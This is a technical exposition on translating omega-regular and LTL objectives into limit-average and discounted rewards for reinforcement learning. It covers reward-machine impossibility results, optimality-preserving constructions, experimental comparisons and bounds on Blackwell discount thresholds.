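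The required penalty still depends on the environment. If some memoryless policy on the product resets with frequency 0.001, this argument requires a penalty of 1,000. The result also covers only memoryless policies on the product. For FG a, an agent with infinite memory can see a once, reset, see it twice, reset, see it three times, and so on. The average penalty then tends to zero because the resets become increasingly rare, even though the agent never stops resetting.

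### Why no abstract machine works for recurrence

Alur and colleagues prove that no abstract reward machine with limit-average reward succeeds in every environment, whether it uses a 20-step window or a cleverer design. For every such machine, there is an MDP in which some policy is optimal for the reward but not for GF b.

Suppose a machine did work in every MDP, with its rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The proof uses cycles in the machine's graph. On a positive cycle the machine reads b at every step, and on a negative cycle it never reads b.

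1. Every positive cycle must have a higher average than every negative cycle. Otherwise, an environment could offer a choice between two deterministic corridors, one that brings the machine to a positive cycle and repeats it, and one that does the same for a negative cycle. The agent would then have no reason to choose the corridor that satisfies the goal. Only finitely many cycles pass through no machine state twice, so among these there is a smallest gap ε > 0.
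2. As in the proof for total reward, some machine state u lies on a negative cycle, of length k, and on a loop that contains b, of length k′. The diluted cycle consists of m rounds of the negative cycle followed by one round of this loop.
3. The diluted cycle contains b, so repeating it satisfies GF b. But its average exceeds that of the negative cycle by at most k′/(mk + k′). For large enough m, this is at most ε/2, so any positive cycle earns at least ε/2 more than the diluted one.
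4. The environment now gives the agent two actions. Action a₁ leads to a positive cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end where b never holds. Action a₂ leads with certainty to the diluted cycle. If p is below 1 but close enough to it, a₁ still earns at least ε/4 more.

The optimal policy for the reward therefore chooses a₁ and achieves the goal with probability p, although a₂ achieves it with probability 1. The last step depends on chance, because without chance both actions would satisfy the goal and a preference for frequent b's would do no harm.

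For the machine with the 20-step window, the positive cycle earns 1 and the negative cycle earns 0, so ε = 1. If b holds once every 42 steps, the machine gives a reward of 1 on 20 of every 42 steps, an average of about 0.476. With p = 0.75, action a₁ earns an expected 0.75, which is higher, so the agent gives up certain success for a 75% chance of it.

A similar argument shows that limit-average reward cannot express persistence, FG b. As with total reward, some machine state lies on both a positive cycle and a loop where b fails at least once. Let α be the positive cycle's average, and let β be the average if b never holds again. Then α must exceed β, because otherwise "b for ever" would not earn more than "never b". Suppose one action leads to the positive cycle with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a dead end without b, so it earns 0.8α + 0.2β. Another action leads to n rounds of the positive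 cycle followed by one pass through the loop, repeated for ever. Its average approaches α as n grows, so for large enough n it earns more than the first action, although it never satisfies FG b.

### What the machines can separate

An abstract machine separates a goal with a clear margin if every trace that satisfies the goal has an average above some threshold, every other trace has one below it, and no average comes within a fixed distance of the threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues divide the machine's graph into components, the largest sets of states that can all reach one another. Every run eventually stays in one component. There, a trace can mix cycles in any proportion, so its average can take any value between those of the worst and best cycles. The threshold cannot lie in this range, so the averages in each component are either all above it or all below it. The component where a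 run stays therefore determines whether its trace satisfies the goal.

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the goal is omega-regular. The construction also shows that it is an obligation, because whether a trace satisfies the goal depends only on the component in which its run ends, and a run can change component only a bounded number of times. Conversely, the machine that gives reward 1 in an obligation automaton's accepting states assigns every trace a value of 0 or 1, which leaves a margin on both sides of a threshold at 1/2. When a margin is required, abstract machines under limit-average reward therefore separate exactly the omega-regular obligations.

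Nondeterminism helps limit-average reward express persistence but not recurrence. In *Quantitative Languages*, Chatterjee et al. take the automaton for FG c with the states "waiting", "committed" and "failed", and give a reward of 1 for each step in "committed" and 0 elsewhere. The best run on a trace then has a limit-average reward of 1 if FG c holds and 0 otherwise.

In an MDP, the agent itself guesses when to commit. The expected average is the probability that the agent guesses and c never fails afterwards. This never exceeds the probability of satisfying FG c, and a policy can reach the best possible probability by guessing after it enters an end component where it can keep c true. Persistence therefore needs no parameter if the agent controls the guess.

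For recurrence, Chatterjee et al. prove that even nondeterministic limit-average automata cannot guarantee a gap between the values of successful and failing traces. If b occurs only after long stretches without it, every run spends nearly all its time in negative cycles. No such cycle has a higher average reward than the best failing trace, so nondeterminism cannot keep the long stretches from diluting the reward for b.

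### What the theorem leaves open

Alur and colleagues' theorem concerns a single machine that reads only labels and must work in every MDP. The proof fixes the machine first, then constructs an environment in which the gaps between b's are long compared with the machine's cycles. The proof does not exclude a rule that builds a machine from the states, actions, starting state and labels of each MDP, even if that machine reads only labels. The theorem for discounted reward did exclude such rules.

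Setting the window length to the number of states is not such a rule, because small transition probabilities can make gaps long even when there are few states. In the two-state building, a robot that returns from the corridor with probability 0.001 per step is away for 1,000 steps on average.

The proof also relies on the machine's finite memory, both for the smallest gap and for the existence of the state u. A reward with an unbounded counter could give n/(n + 1) at each step, where n is the number of times b has held so far. Its average would be 1 exactly if b held infinitely often, so a threshold of 1 would define recurrence on single traces. *Quantitative Languages* notes that a translation from recurrence to limit averages exists in this topological sense, but that no finite automaton can carry it out. Even this reward can favor the wrong policy when outcomes are random. A policy under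 which b always holds exactly 99 times has an expected average of 0.99, while one under which b holds infinitely often with probability 0.9 and otherwise never holds has an expected average of only 0.9.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a rule of the kind the theorem does not exclude, built from machines that also read the environment's states and actions.

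## How memory makes limit-average reward sufficient

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner, Witzman, Rabinovich and Ong show how to build a reward machine for any omega-regular objective from the environment's states, actions and labels and a deterministic Rabin automaton for the objective. Any policy that is optimal for the machine's limit-average reward is also optimal for the original objective.

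### Why the reward needs memory

Le and colleagues first show that a Markovian reward is not enough, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car is either on the road or at the station, and every action is deterministic. On the road it can wait or drive to the station, and from the station it drives back.

A Markovian reward gives the same amount, x, for every step of waiting on the road. A car that visits the station once and then waits forever has a limit average of x, because the few steps of the trip don't affect the long-run average. A car that waits from the start and never gets petrol has the same limit average, so no Markovian reward can make the successful car optimal without making the failing one optimal too. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help, since nothing in this example is uncertain.

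A reward machine with three states solves the problem. It counts visits to the station (none, one, or more than one) and gives a reward of 1 at each step where the count is one.

Recurrence also needs memory if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and should charge infinitely often. Action a takes it to a charging room with probability p₁, where it can charge forever, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b leaves it in the hall with probability p₂ and otherwise takes it to a booth with a charger, from which it returns to the hall. If both probabilities are 1, only a achieves the goal, so a step in the charging room must earn more reward than a step in the hall. If both are very slightly below 1, repeating b leads to the booth infinitely often with probability 1, while a succeeds only with probability p₁. But the long-run averages are almost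 the same as before, so a still earns more. Le and colleagues use an environment with this structure to prove that no Markovian reward works for all transition probabilities.

One bit of memory is enough here, to record whether the robot has visited the booth. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in the charging room. After the robot has visited the booth, the machine also gives 1 for each step in the hall or the booth. Repeating b earns 0 if p₂ is 1, but if p₂ is any lower, the robot eventually reaches the booth and earns 1 per step from then on. The limit average of repeating b therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p₂ drops below 1, and so does its probability of success.

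### End components as plans

The general construction uses end components of the product of the environment and the goal's automaton. An end component is a set of product states with one or more permitted actions for each state. These actions never lead out of the set, and they make every state in it reachable from every other. Whether these conditions hold depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

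Under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. Le and colleagues use this result, which is due to de Alfaro. If a repeated action had a fixed chance of leading outside the repeated states, the run would leave them infinitely often because it takes that action infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

An end component is accepting if, for some pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of the Rabin condition, it contains a state from Aᵢ and none from Rᵢ. Giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component does not ensure that the robot meets its goal. In the patrol robot's two-state building, where the goal is to charge again and again, the dock and the corridor together form an accepting end component, so the robot would earn 1 per step even if it patrolled the corridor for ever.

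Le and colleagues therefore use accepting simple end components, which permit only one action in each state and so amount to a plan. An agent that follows the plan visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1, and so meets the Rabin condition. In the two-state building, one such plan is to stay on the dock, and the other is to keep leaving and coming straight back.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If a state permits several actions, at least one of them starts a path that reaches a state in Aᵢ without returning to the original state. One can keep that action, delete another, and drop all states the agent can no longer reach from the original state. The result is still an accepting end component, with fewer actions. Repeating this step eventually leaves one action per state.

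### A machine for known transitions

Suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The construction then works as follows:

1. List accepting simple end components C₁, …, Cₙ that together cover every product state belonging to any such component. The list never needs more components than there are product states.
2. In each covered state, prescribe the action of the lowest-numbered component that contains it.
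3. Give a reward of 1 for every step in a covered state and 0 for every other step.
4. If the agent takes any other action in a covered state, give 0 for ever after.

The prescribed actions may lead from one component to a lower-numbered one, but never to a higher-numbered one, so an agent that follows them eventually stays in a single component. A run's limit average is 1 if the agent at some point enters a covered state and never deviates from the prescribed actions from then on, and 0 otherwise.

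For the patrol robot, the designer could list only the plan of leaving and coming back, because it covers both states. A robot that follows this plan earns 1 per step, both in the corridor and on the dock. One that never leaves the dock earns 0, even though it charges at every step. The reward identifies one successful policy but doesn't rank the others.

In the two-wing building, a reward of 1 per step on a dock led to the wrong choice when the near wing had a 0.1 risk of a fall, because the near wing earned 0.9 and the safe far wing only 0.1. With the new reward, every step of the far circuit earns 1, including the nine steps between docks, so the far wing is worth 1 and the near wing 0.9. These values would be the same even if the circuit passed a dock only every 1,000 steps.

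Le and colleagues leave open whether the list can be computed in polynomial time, but they give a variant that can be. It takes one simple component from each maximal accepting end component, where "maximal" means that no larger accepting end component contains it. An agent elsewhere in the maximal component must first move to the simple one, but this delay doesn't affect the limit average.

### A machine that records transitions

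If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, a fixed list may be wrong. In the hall, a machine built on the assumption that b can lead to the booth would give a reward of 1 at every step while the robot repeats b. If p₂ is in fact 1, the robot would earn the maximum reward without ever charging.

The general machine therefore records which transitions of the product have occurred so far. Its state has three parts: the automaton state q, the record E and a flag. For every possible record E, the designer prepares a list of components in advance, as if the transitions in E were the only possible ones. The machine starts with an empty record and the flag up, and follows these rules:

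- After a new transition, add it to the record and raise the flag.
- After a transition already on record, lower the flag if the agent was in a covered state and deviated from the prescribed action.
- Give a reward of 1 if the flag is up and the record's list covers the current state, and 0 otherwise.

The car in the petrol example earns 0 at first. After it has visited the station, returned and waited one step, the record contains a transition from "on the road after one visit" back to the same state. This loop is an accepting simple end component, so every further step of waiting earns 1. If the car drives to the station again, the count of visits can never return to one, and the car earns 0 from then on.

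A record can be misleading for a long time without affecting the limit average. On the slippery version of the far circuit, the robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step. Once it has completed the circuit without falling, the recorded transitions form an accepting simple end component, and the robot earns 1 per step until it falls, which takes about 100 steps on average. After that it earns 0 forever, so its limit average is 0, the correct value for a route on which it is certain to fail eventually. If the chance of falling is 0.05%, the undeserved rewards last for about 2,000 steps, but the limit average is still 0.

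### The two halves of the proof

The first half of the proof shows that any policy's limit-average reward is at most its probability of achieving the goal. There are only finitely many possible transitions, so on every run the record eventually stops changing. If the run has a limit average of 1, it then stays forever in a component from the final record's list and repeats the prescribed actions. With probability 1, repeating these actions forever produces every one of their possible outcomes, so the final record contains them all. The component is therefore also an accepting simple end component of the real product, and the run achieves the goal.

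For the second half, Le and colleagues take any policy π and construct a policy π′ whose limit-average reward is at least π's probability of success. π′ imitates π until it reaches a state in a real accepting simple end component. From then on, it takes the actions the list gives for the true set of possible transitions. With probability 1, every successful run of π enters such a component, so the probability that π′ enters one is at least the probability that π succeeds.

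The machine's incomplete record eventually prescribes the same actions as π′. After π′ enters the component, it takes only one action in each state, so the record cannot contain a competing plan for these states. Once π′ has made all the component's transitions, the record's list covers them and prescribes exactly the actions that π′ takes. A designer couldn't write down π′ without knowing the environment, but the proof requires only that π′ exists.

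Let V be the highest achievable probability of success. The second half implies that the highest achievable reward is at least V, so a policy that maximizes the reward earns at least V. The first half then implies that this policy succeeds with probability at least V. The same argument shows that a policy whose reward is within ε of the optimum succeeds with probability within ε of V. Alur and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails for discounted reward, even for reachability.

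The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction, because a policy can succeed with probability 1 and still have a limit average of 0. This matters for learning programs that keep giving every action a positive probability. In the two-state building, such a policy charges infinitely often with probability 1. But once all transitions have been recorded, it will eventually break the plan, so its limit average is 0 however rarely it explores.

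### Why abstract machines cannot do this

In their impossibility proof for abstract machines, Alur and colleagues lengthen the gaps between occurrences of b until a policy that is certain to succeed earns too little reward. Le and colleagues' machine gives the same reward during a gap as at b, provided the agent is following a plan that makes another b certain, so the average reward no longer depends on how often b occurs.

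A machine that reads only labels cannot in general distinguish such a gap from one that never ends, since both produce a long sequence of labels without b. Le and colleagues' machine can also compare each action with the one prescribed for the current state. This ties it to a particular set of states and actions, so an environment with more states needs a new machine even if the goal is the same.

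When the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine has only one state more than the goal's automaton. Le and colleagues conjecture that this size is essentially minimal. The general machine is exponentially larger because it needs a different state for every possible record. In the car example, the automaton has three states, so the product has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 conceivable transitions (three visit counts, two places, two actions and two next places). This allows 2²⁴ records. Including the automaton state and the flag, the general machine has about 100 million states, compared with four when the transitions are known. With ten places, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible records.

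A program can update the record as it goes instead of storing the whole machine, and in the car example the record can change at most 24 times in one run. But an ordinary learning algorithm treats the same place with two different records as two different states, so it may have to learn values for a very large number of states.

The record also prevents the product from being communicating (every state reachable from every other), because the agent can never return to a state with a shorter record. Most convergence proofs for average-reward learning assume this property or a similar one. Without such an assumption, the problem is what *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) calls the multichain case, which includes every MDP. Le and colleagues provide a learning algorithm for this case, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) approaches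 it by hierarchical decomposition.

### Learning in a single run

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues had already found a translation with a small machine for a narrower class of problems in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They wanted an agent to learn during a single endless run, with no resets to the starting state. The agent will make mistakes while it learns, so both the environment and the goal must allow it to recover. They therefore assume a communicating environment and an absolute liveness goal, meaning that any trace that satisfies the goal still does so after any finite beginning is added to it.

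Kazemi and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the agent reset the automaton for a penalty. Without resets, an irreversible transition in the automaton could keep the product of environment and automaton from being communicating, because some states could no longer be reached. With resets, the agent can return to the environment's starting state, reset the automaton and reach any state of the product from there. Kazemi and colleagues can therefore use Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that estimates the best average reward along with the values of actions.

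Resetting the automaton doesn't change the environment. Finitely many resets are harmless for an absolute liveness goal because everything before the last one is a finite prefix. The penalty for resetting has to be large enough that an optimal memoryless policy on the product eventually stops resetting. If such a policy has a positive average reward, it must earn the same average wherever it settles, because otherwise the agent could travel to a place with a higher average. Every place where it settles therefore contains an accepting transition that recurs, and the policy achieves the goal with probability 1. If the best average is 0, the agent can't reach any accepting transition, so no policy can achieve the goal.

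If the penalty is large enough, every memoryless policy on the product that has the highest average reward therefore also has the highest probability of success. Policies with unlimited memory, however, can earn the highest average reward without achieving the goal by resetting less and less often. The machine needs only the automaton's states and, apart from the resets, reads only labels. This result is compatible with Alur and colleagues' theorem because the theorem's counterexample contains a dead end and so is not communicating.

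*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, the longer journal version, points out that for any satisfiable omega-regular goal φ, the weaker goal "eventually φ" has absolute liveness. But replacing φ with "eventually φ" can change the goal considerably. "Never overheat" becomes "from some point on, never overheat", which allows overheating any finite number of times. "Visit the petrol station exactly once" becomes "visit it at least once but only finitely often".

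The journal version also allows environments with states that every policy eventually leaves for good, if the goal is a stable absolute liveness property, such as GF c or FG c.

### Experiments with and without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the ζ construction of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues on ten communicating environments. In the first test, all three methods had to learn in a single run. For each method and environment, Kazemi and colleagues trained with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps each. In many of the environments, the older methods failed with all 200 combinations. The new method reached a success probability of 1 in every environment with some combinations, but not with all of them.

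In this test, the older methods ran without the restarts they were designed for. In a second test they had restarts, while the new method still learned in a single run. Kazemi and colleagues tuned every method by hand and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives average training times in seconds for six of the ten environments.

| Environment | States | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | ζ construction | Two discount factors |
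|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Each of the three methods was the fastest in three of the ten environments, and the tenth was a tie. The new method was the slowest on the two largest environments, so its main advantage is that it needs no restarts. A reset penalty of −1 was enough in eight environments, but the penalty was −2 in doublegrid and −150 in adverse. The penalty is therefore often easy to choose, but a designer can't rely on the default.

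The implementation also resets the automaton and applies the penalty as soon as the automaton reaches a state from which it can never accept. This saves the agent from spending time in such states and doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The journal version adds a second objective, which is to earn the highest average of some other reward among the policies that achieve the goal with the highest probability. The agent normally collects this other reward, but at each step a switch flips with a small probability β, and the agent then earns less until it makes an accepting transition. If β is small enough and the penalties for resets are large enough, the learned finite-memory policy comes within any chosen ε of the best average. Letting β shrink towards 0 during the run attains the best average exactly, but requires unlimited memory. In seven test environments with 2 to 28 states, the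 learned policies all achieved the goal with probability 1. In the smallest environment, they earned 0.999 out of a possible 1.

### Finding the end components first

Later work avoids the exponential record by identifying which transitions matter before searching for a good policy. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study an agent that should maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a required probability. For example, a robot might have to keep servicing several locations while returning to its charger infinitely often with probability at least 0.9.

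Their algorithm has a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It uses the samples to identify the maximal end components, then merges each into a single state. From there, the agent can either leave or choose a new action, "stay", which leads to a final state that records which of the two sets the component contains. This turns recurrence into reachability, so a reward of 1 per step in the right final states gives exactly the right limit average.

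An agent that chooses "stay" takes random actions inside the component forever, so with probability 1 it visits every state there infinitely often. The reward therefore doesn't have to enforce a plan, and the agent can't remain in a part of the component that fails the goal. Wagner and colleagues show that the algorithm needs to know only the maximal end components to do the merging, not the exact probabilities or even all the possible transitions.

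The additional requirement can make randomness necessary. Suppose an agent can either wait safely forever or leave and reach a target or a forbidden state with equal probability. It must avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9. The best policy chooses at the start to leave with probability 0.2 and otherwise waits forever, so it reaches the target with probability 0.1. A memoryless policy cannot do this, because if it has any positive chance of leaving at each step, the agent is certain to leave eventually. Wagner and colleagues prove that a random choice at the start between two memoryless policies is always enough, if these policies may themselves act at random. If they must be deterministic, one additional bit of memory is enough, and the agent can use it to alternate between the two sets.

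*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) covers all LTL goals in a similar way, but its algorithm must be given the smallest transition probability. The algorithm first learns the graph of possible transitions, then searches for a policy that reaches accepting end components and avoids the others. Wagner and colleagues don't need this probability if convergence in the limit is enough, but they leave the extension from recurrence to all omega-regular objectives for future work.

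## How close to one the discount factor must be

With enough memory, limit-average reward can express every omega-regular objective, but the simplest and most general algorithms are for discounted reward. A designer might therefore keep discounting and choose a discount factor very close to 1. This works in any single environment if the average of the same rewards expresses the goal, but how close to 1 the factor must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

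### The average as a limit of discounted values

A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ therefore turns it into a weighted average of the rewards, in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. As γ rises towards 1, the weights spread over more steps, and the total weight on the first n steps tends to 0 for any fixed n. For a memoryless policy in a finite MDP, the weighted average tends to the limit-average reward. The same is true of finite-memory policies, because they are memoryless on the product of the MDP with the policy's memory.

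The table shows 1 − γ times the discounted value for three ways of patrolling, with a reward of 1 per step on the dock.

| Behaviour | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves the dock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On the dock at steps 0, 10, 20, … | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.1005 | 0.1 |
| On the dock for two steps, then never again | 0.19 | 0.0199 | 0.0020 | 0 |

The robot that gives up still ranks above the one that charges every tenth step at γ = 0.9, but correctly ranks below it at γ = 0.99.

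Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, use a more exact version of this limit. They replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. If the first reward is discounted too, the value of a memoryless policy for small ρ is

g/ρ + h + (terms that vanish as ρ → 0),

where g is the limit-average reward and h, the bias, measures the lasting effect of early rewards. For the robot that gives up after two steps, g is 0 and h is 2. When ρ is small enough, the policy with the larger g has the larger value, and h matters only if the averages are equal.

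### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ above some threshold below 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The values of a memoryless policy solve a system of linear equations that contains γ, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values from the same state is also such a ratio, so it is either always 0 or 0 for only finitely many γ. Since a finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic memoryless policies, there is a threshold below 1 above which the order of any two policies' values no longer changes. Any of these policies that is optimal for one γ above that threshold is therefore optimal for every γ between the threshold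 and 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest limit-average reward. For every γ above the threshold, its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's, and this remains true after multiplying both values by 1 − γ and letting γ tend to 1.

The converse fails because early rewards do not affect the limit average. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent chooses one of three actions and soon reaches and stays in a state where every reward is 0. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives 0, then 6, then −8, and action C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. All three have a limit average of 0, so all are average-optimal. But as the discount factor approaches 1, their discounted values tend to 1, −2 and 8/9, so only A is Blackwell optimal.

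Blackwell optimality is stricter than limit-average optimality, but the extra strictness does no harm for a yes-or-no goal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per step after reaching a target, a ten-step route and a thousand-step route both have a limit average of 1 and both achieve the goal, but a Blackwell-optimal policy takes the shorter one.

The same example shows that "the threshold" can mean two things. Action B is optimal for γ between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is optimal from 1/2 onwards. But at γ = 3/4, C is worth 1, the same as A, so an algorithm that uses this factor might return C, which isn't Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest number above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. Here it is 3/4, although A is optimal from 1/2. They point out that earlier papers often confused the two thresholds.

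A designer also cannot find the threshold by raising γ until the optimal policy stops changing. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the boundaries between these segments can fall almost anywhere. In their example with six states and two policies, the optimal policy switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and adding states allows more switches at any chosen discount factors. A policy that is optimal at both 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be optimal at 0.999.

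### One small probability moves the threshold

The four-state environment from the impossibility proof shows how much the threshold can vary. Suppose the first action reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and the second leads to the waiting state, from which the agent succeeds with probability q at each step. The second action is the right choice for any q above 0.

Let success earn a reward of 1, and start the clock so that immediate success is not discounted. The first action is then worth 0.9. The value w of the waiting state satisfies w = q + (1 − q)γw, which gives w = q/(1 − γ + γq), and the second action is worth γw. It has the higher value only if

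γ > 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1q).

| q | Average wait in steps | γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.98901 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99889 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999889 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.999989 |

Giving a reward of 1 at every step after success, instead of a single reward of 1, multiplies both values by 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold stays the same. With that reward, the limit averages are 0.9 and 1, so maximizing the limit average leads to the correct choice for every positive q.

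No single discount factor below 1 works for every q, because the threshold tends to 1 as q tends to 0. When q = 0, the waiting state never leads to the goal, and every γ correctly favours the first action. The difficulty therefore comes from small positive probabilities, which are hard for a learner to distinguish from 0. If the first action succeeds with probability p instead of 0.9, the threshold is p/(p + (1 − p)q), which also tends to 1 as p tends to 1.

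The same is true of safety goals. In the two-wing building, the near wing carried a 50% risk of a fall at the first step, and the slippery far wing carried a risk of h at every step. With a reward of −1 for each step in the stairwell, the robot correctly chooses the near wing only if γ exceeds (1 − 2h)/(1 − h), which is about 0.9899 for h = 1% and 0.9995 for h = 0.05%.

A designer who faces only finitely many environments can choose a discount factor above the largest of their thresholds. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this argument for a finite collection of reasoning problems, treating each as an MDP that ends after a limited number of steps. Each problem's threshold is below 1, so the largest is too, and any discount factor between it and 1 works for all of them. The argument fails for the waiting state because q can take infinitely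 many values.

### Bounds for a known environment

Computing the exact threshold by comparing all pairs of policies is impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. But an upper bound on the threshold, computed from only a few features of the MDP, is enough, since any discount factor between the threshold and 1 also works.

The features must include some information about the transition probabilities, as the waiting state shows. The usual assumption is that these probabilities are all multiples of 1/M for some whole number M. This leaves only finitely many transition tables for given states and actions and rules out arbitrarily small values of q.

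The bounds come from the fact that a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot have a positive root very close to 0 unless some coefficient is large. The threshold is a root of such a polynomial. With q = 0.001, the two actions above have equal values when 9,000ρ − 1 = 0. If no coefficient exceeds H in size, every positive root is at least 1/(2H), by a bound due to Cauchy. Here H = 9,000, so the bound is 1/18,000, and the actual root is 1/9,000.

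According to Allamigeon and colleagues, Andersson and Miltersen derived the first such bound in 2009, for two-player games that include MDPs as the one-player case. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a bound for MDPs that needs no assumptions about which states the agent can reach from which. They work with γ instead of ρ and use a bound on the distance between any two roots of a polynomial, one of which is 1. For n states, with rewards that are also multiples of 1/M and are at most r/M in size, the Blackwell discount factor is below 1 − η, where

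η = 1/(2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N), with N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · r · M^(2n) · 4ⁿ.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, improved this with better estimates of the coefficients and a bound that only has to separate a root from 1. Allamigeon and colleagues then reduced the polynomials themselves. They proved that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which roughly halves the polynomials' degree. If the rewards are whole numbers no larger than W in size, their result is

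1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where ρ is the interest rate at the threshold and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

The environment with the waiting state has n = 4, and M = 1,000 when q = 0.001. The table below shows how small 1 − γ must be under each bound, with the rewards scaled to suit each formula.

| | 1 − γ |
|---|---|
| Exact threshold | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues (2026) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
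| Gaubert and colleagues (2025) | 9 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹⁷ |

The newest bound is still far from the exact value here, but in other environments a factor that close to 1 is necessary. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which the agent tries to climb a ladder. It can rest at the bottom for a reward of 0, or try to climb, with a reward of −1 for each attempt. An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 steps in a row go well, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Climbing has a limit average of 1, so it is the better policy in the long run. But with M = 10 and n = 7 states, an attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a discounting agent will climb only if 1 − γ is below about one in a million.

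In general, 1/ρ must be at least Mⁿ⁻¹ on the ladder. The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ in the bound is therefore unavoidable, and a gap of at most 2ⁿ⁺³ remains open. A designer who wants only an average-optimal policy still needs 1/ρ to be this large, because resting and climbing have different averages.

Even the 2023 bound is useful for planning in a known environment. A factor like 1 − 10⁻¹⁹⁶ takes only about 200 digits to write, and linear programming can solve a discounted MDP in time polynomial in the number of digits. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to obtain a polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal policies. Methods that repeatedly update the values are much slower, because the number of updates they need grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

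Together, these results show that every omega-regular objective has a suitable discounted reward in every known finite MDP with rational probabilities. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the smaller reward machine from *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives rewards of 0 and 1 whose limit-average-optimal policies are right for the objective. If the designer also knows M, the bound gives a discount factor that makes the discounted-optimal policies right too. With a two-state goal automaton in the patrol robot's building, the product with the machine has six states, so any ρ below 1/(140M⁵) is small enough. This doesn't contradict the four-state impossibility proof, because there the opponent chooses the probabilities after seeing γ.

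M is rarely known in practice. Allamigeon and colleagues note that a common denominator arises naturally when someone estimates probabilities as frequencies in a data set. The bound then holds for the estimated model, but the true environment may need a larger discount factor.

### From parity games to discounted games

Game theorists use the same step from averages to discounting, with an opponent in place of chance. Two players, Eve and Adam, move a token along the edges of a finite graph, and the token's position determines who moves next. In a parity game, every position has a priority, a whole number from 0 to d, and Eve wins if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. As *Faster Algorithms for Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (2017) notes, recurrence ("b infinitely often") and persistence ("eventually always b") need only two priorities. For recurrence, positions with b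 get 0 and all others get 1. For persistence, positions without b get 1 and all others get 2. With more priorities, parity conditions on deterministic automata can express every omega-regular objective.

A reduction that Jurdziński described in 1998 turns the priorities into rewards. On a graph with n positions, a position with priority p earns nᵈ⁻ᵖ if p is even and −nᵈ⁻ᵖ if p is odd. For recurrence, each b earns n and every other step earns −1. For persistence, each step without b earns −n and every other step earns 1. *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (2011) states that Eve wins the parity game exactly if she can guarantee a limit average of at least 0.

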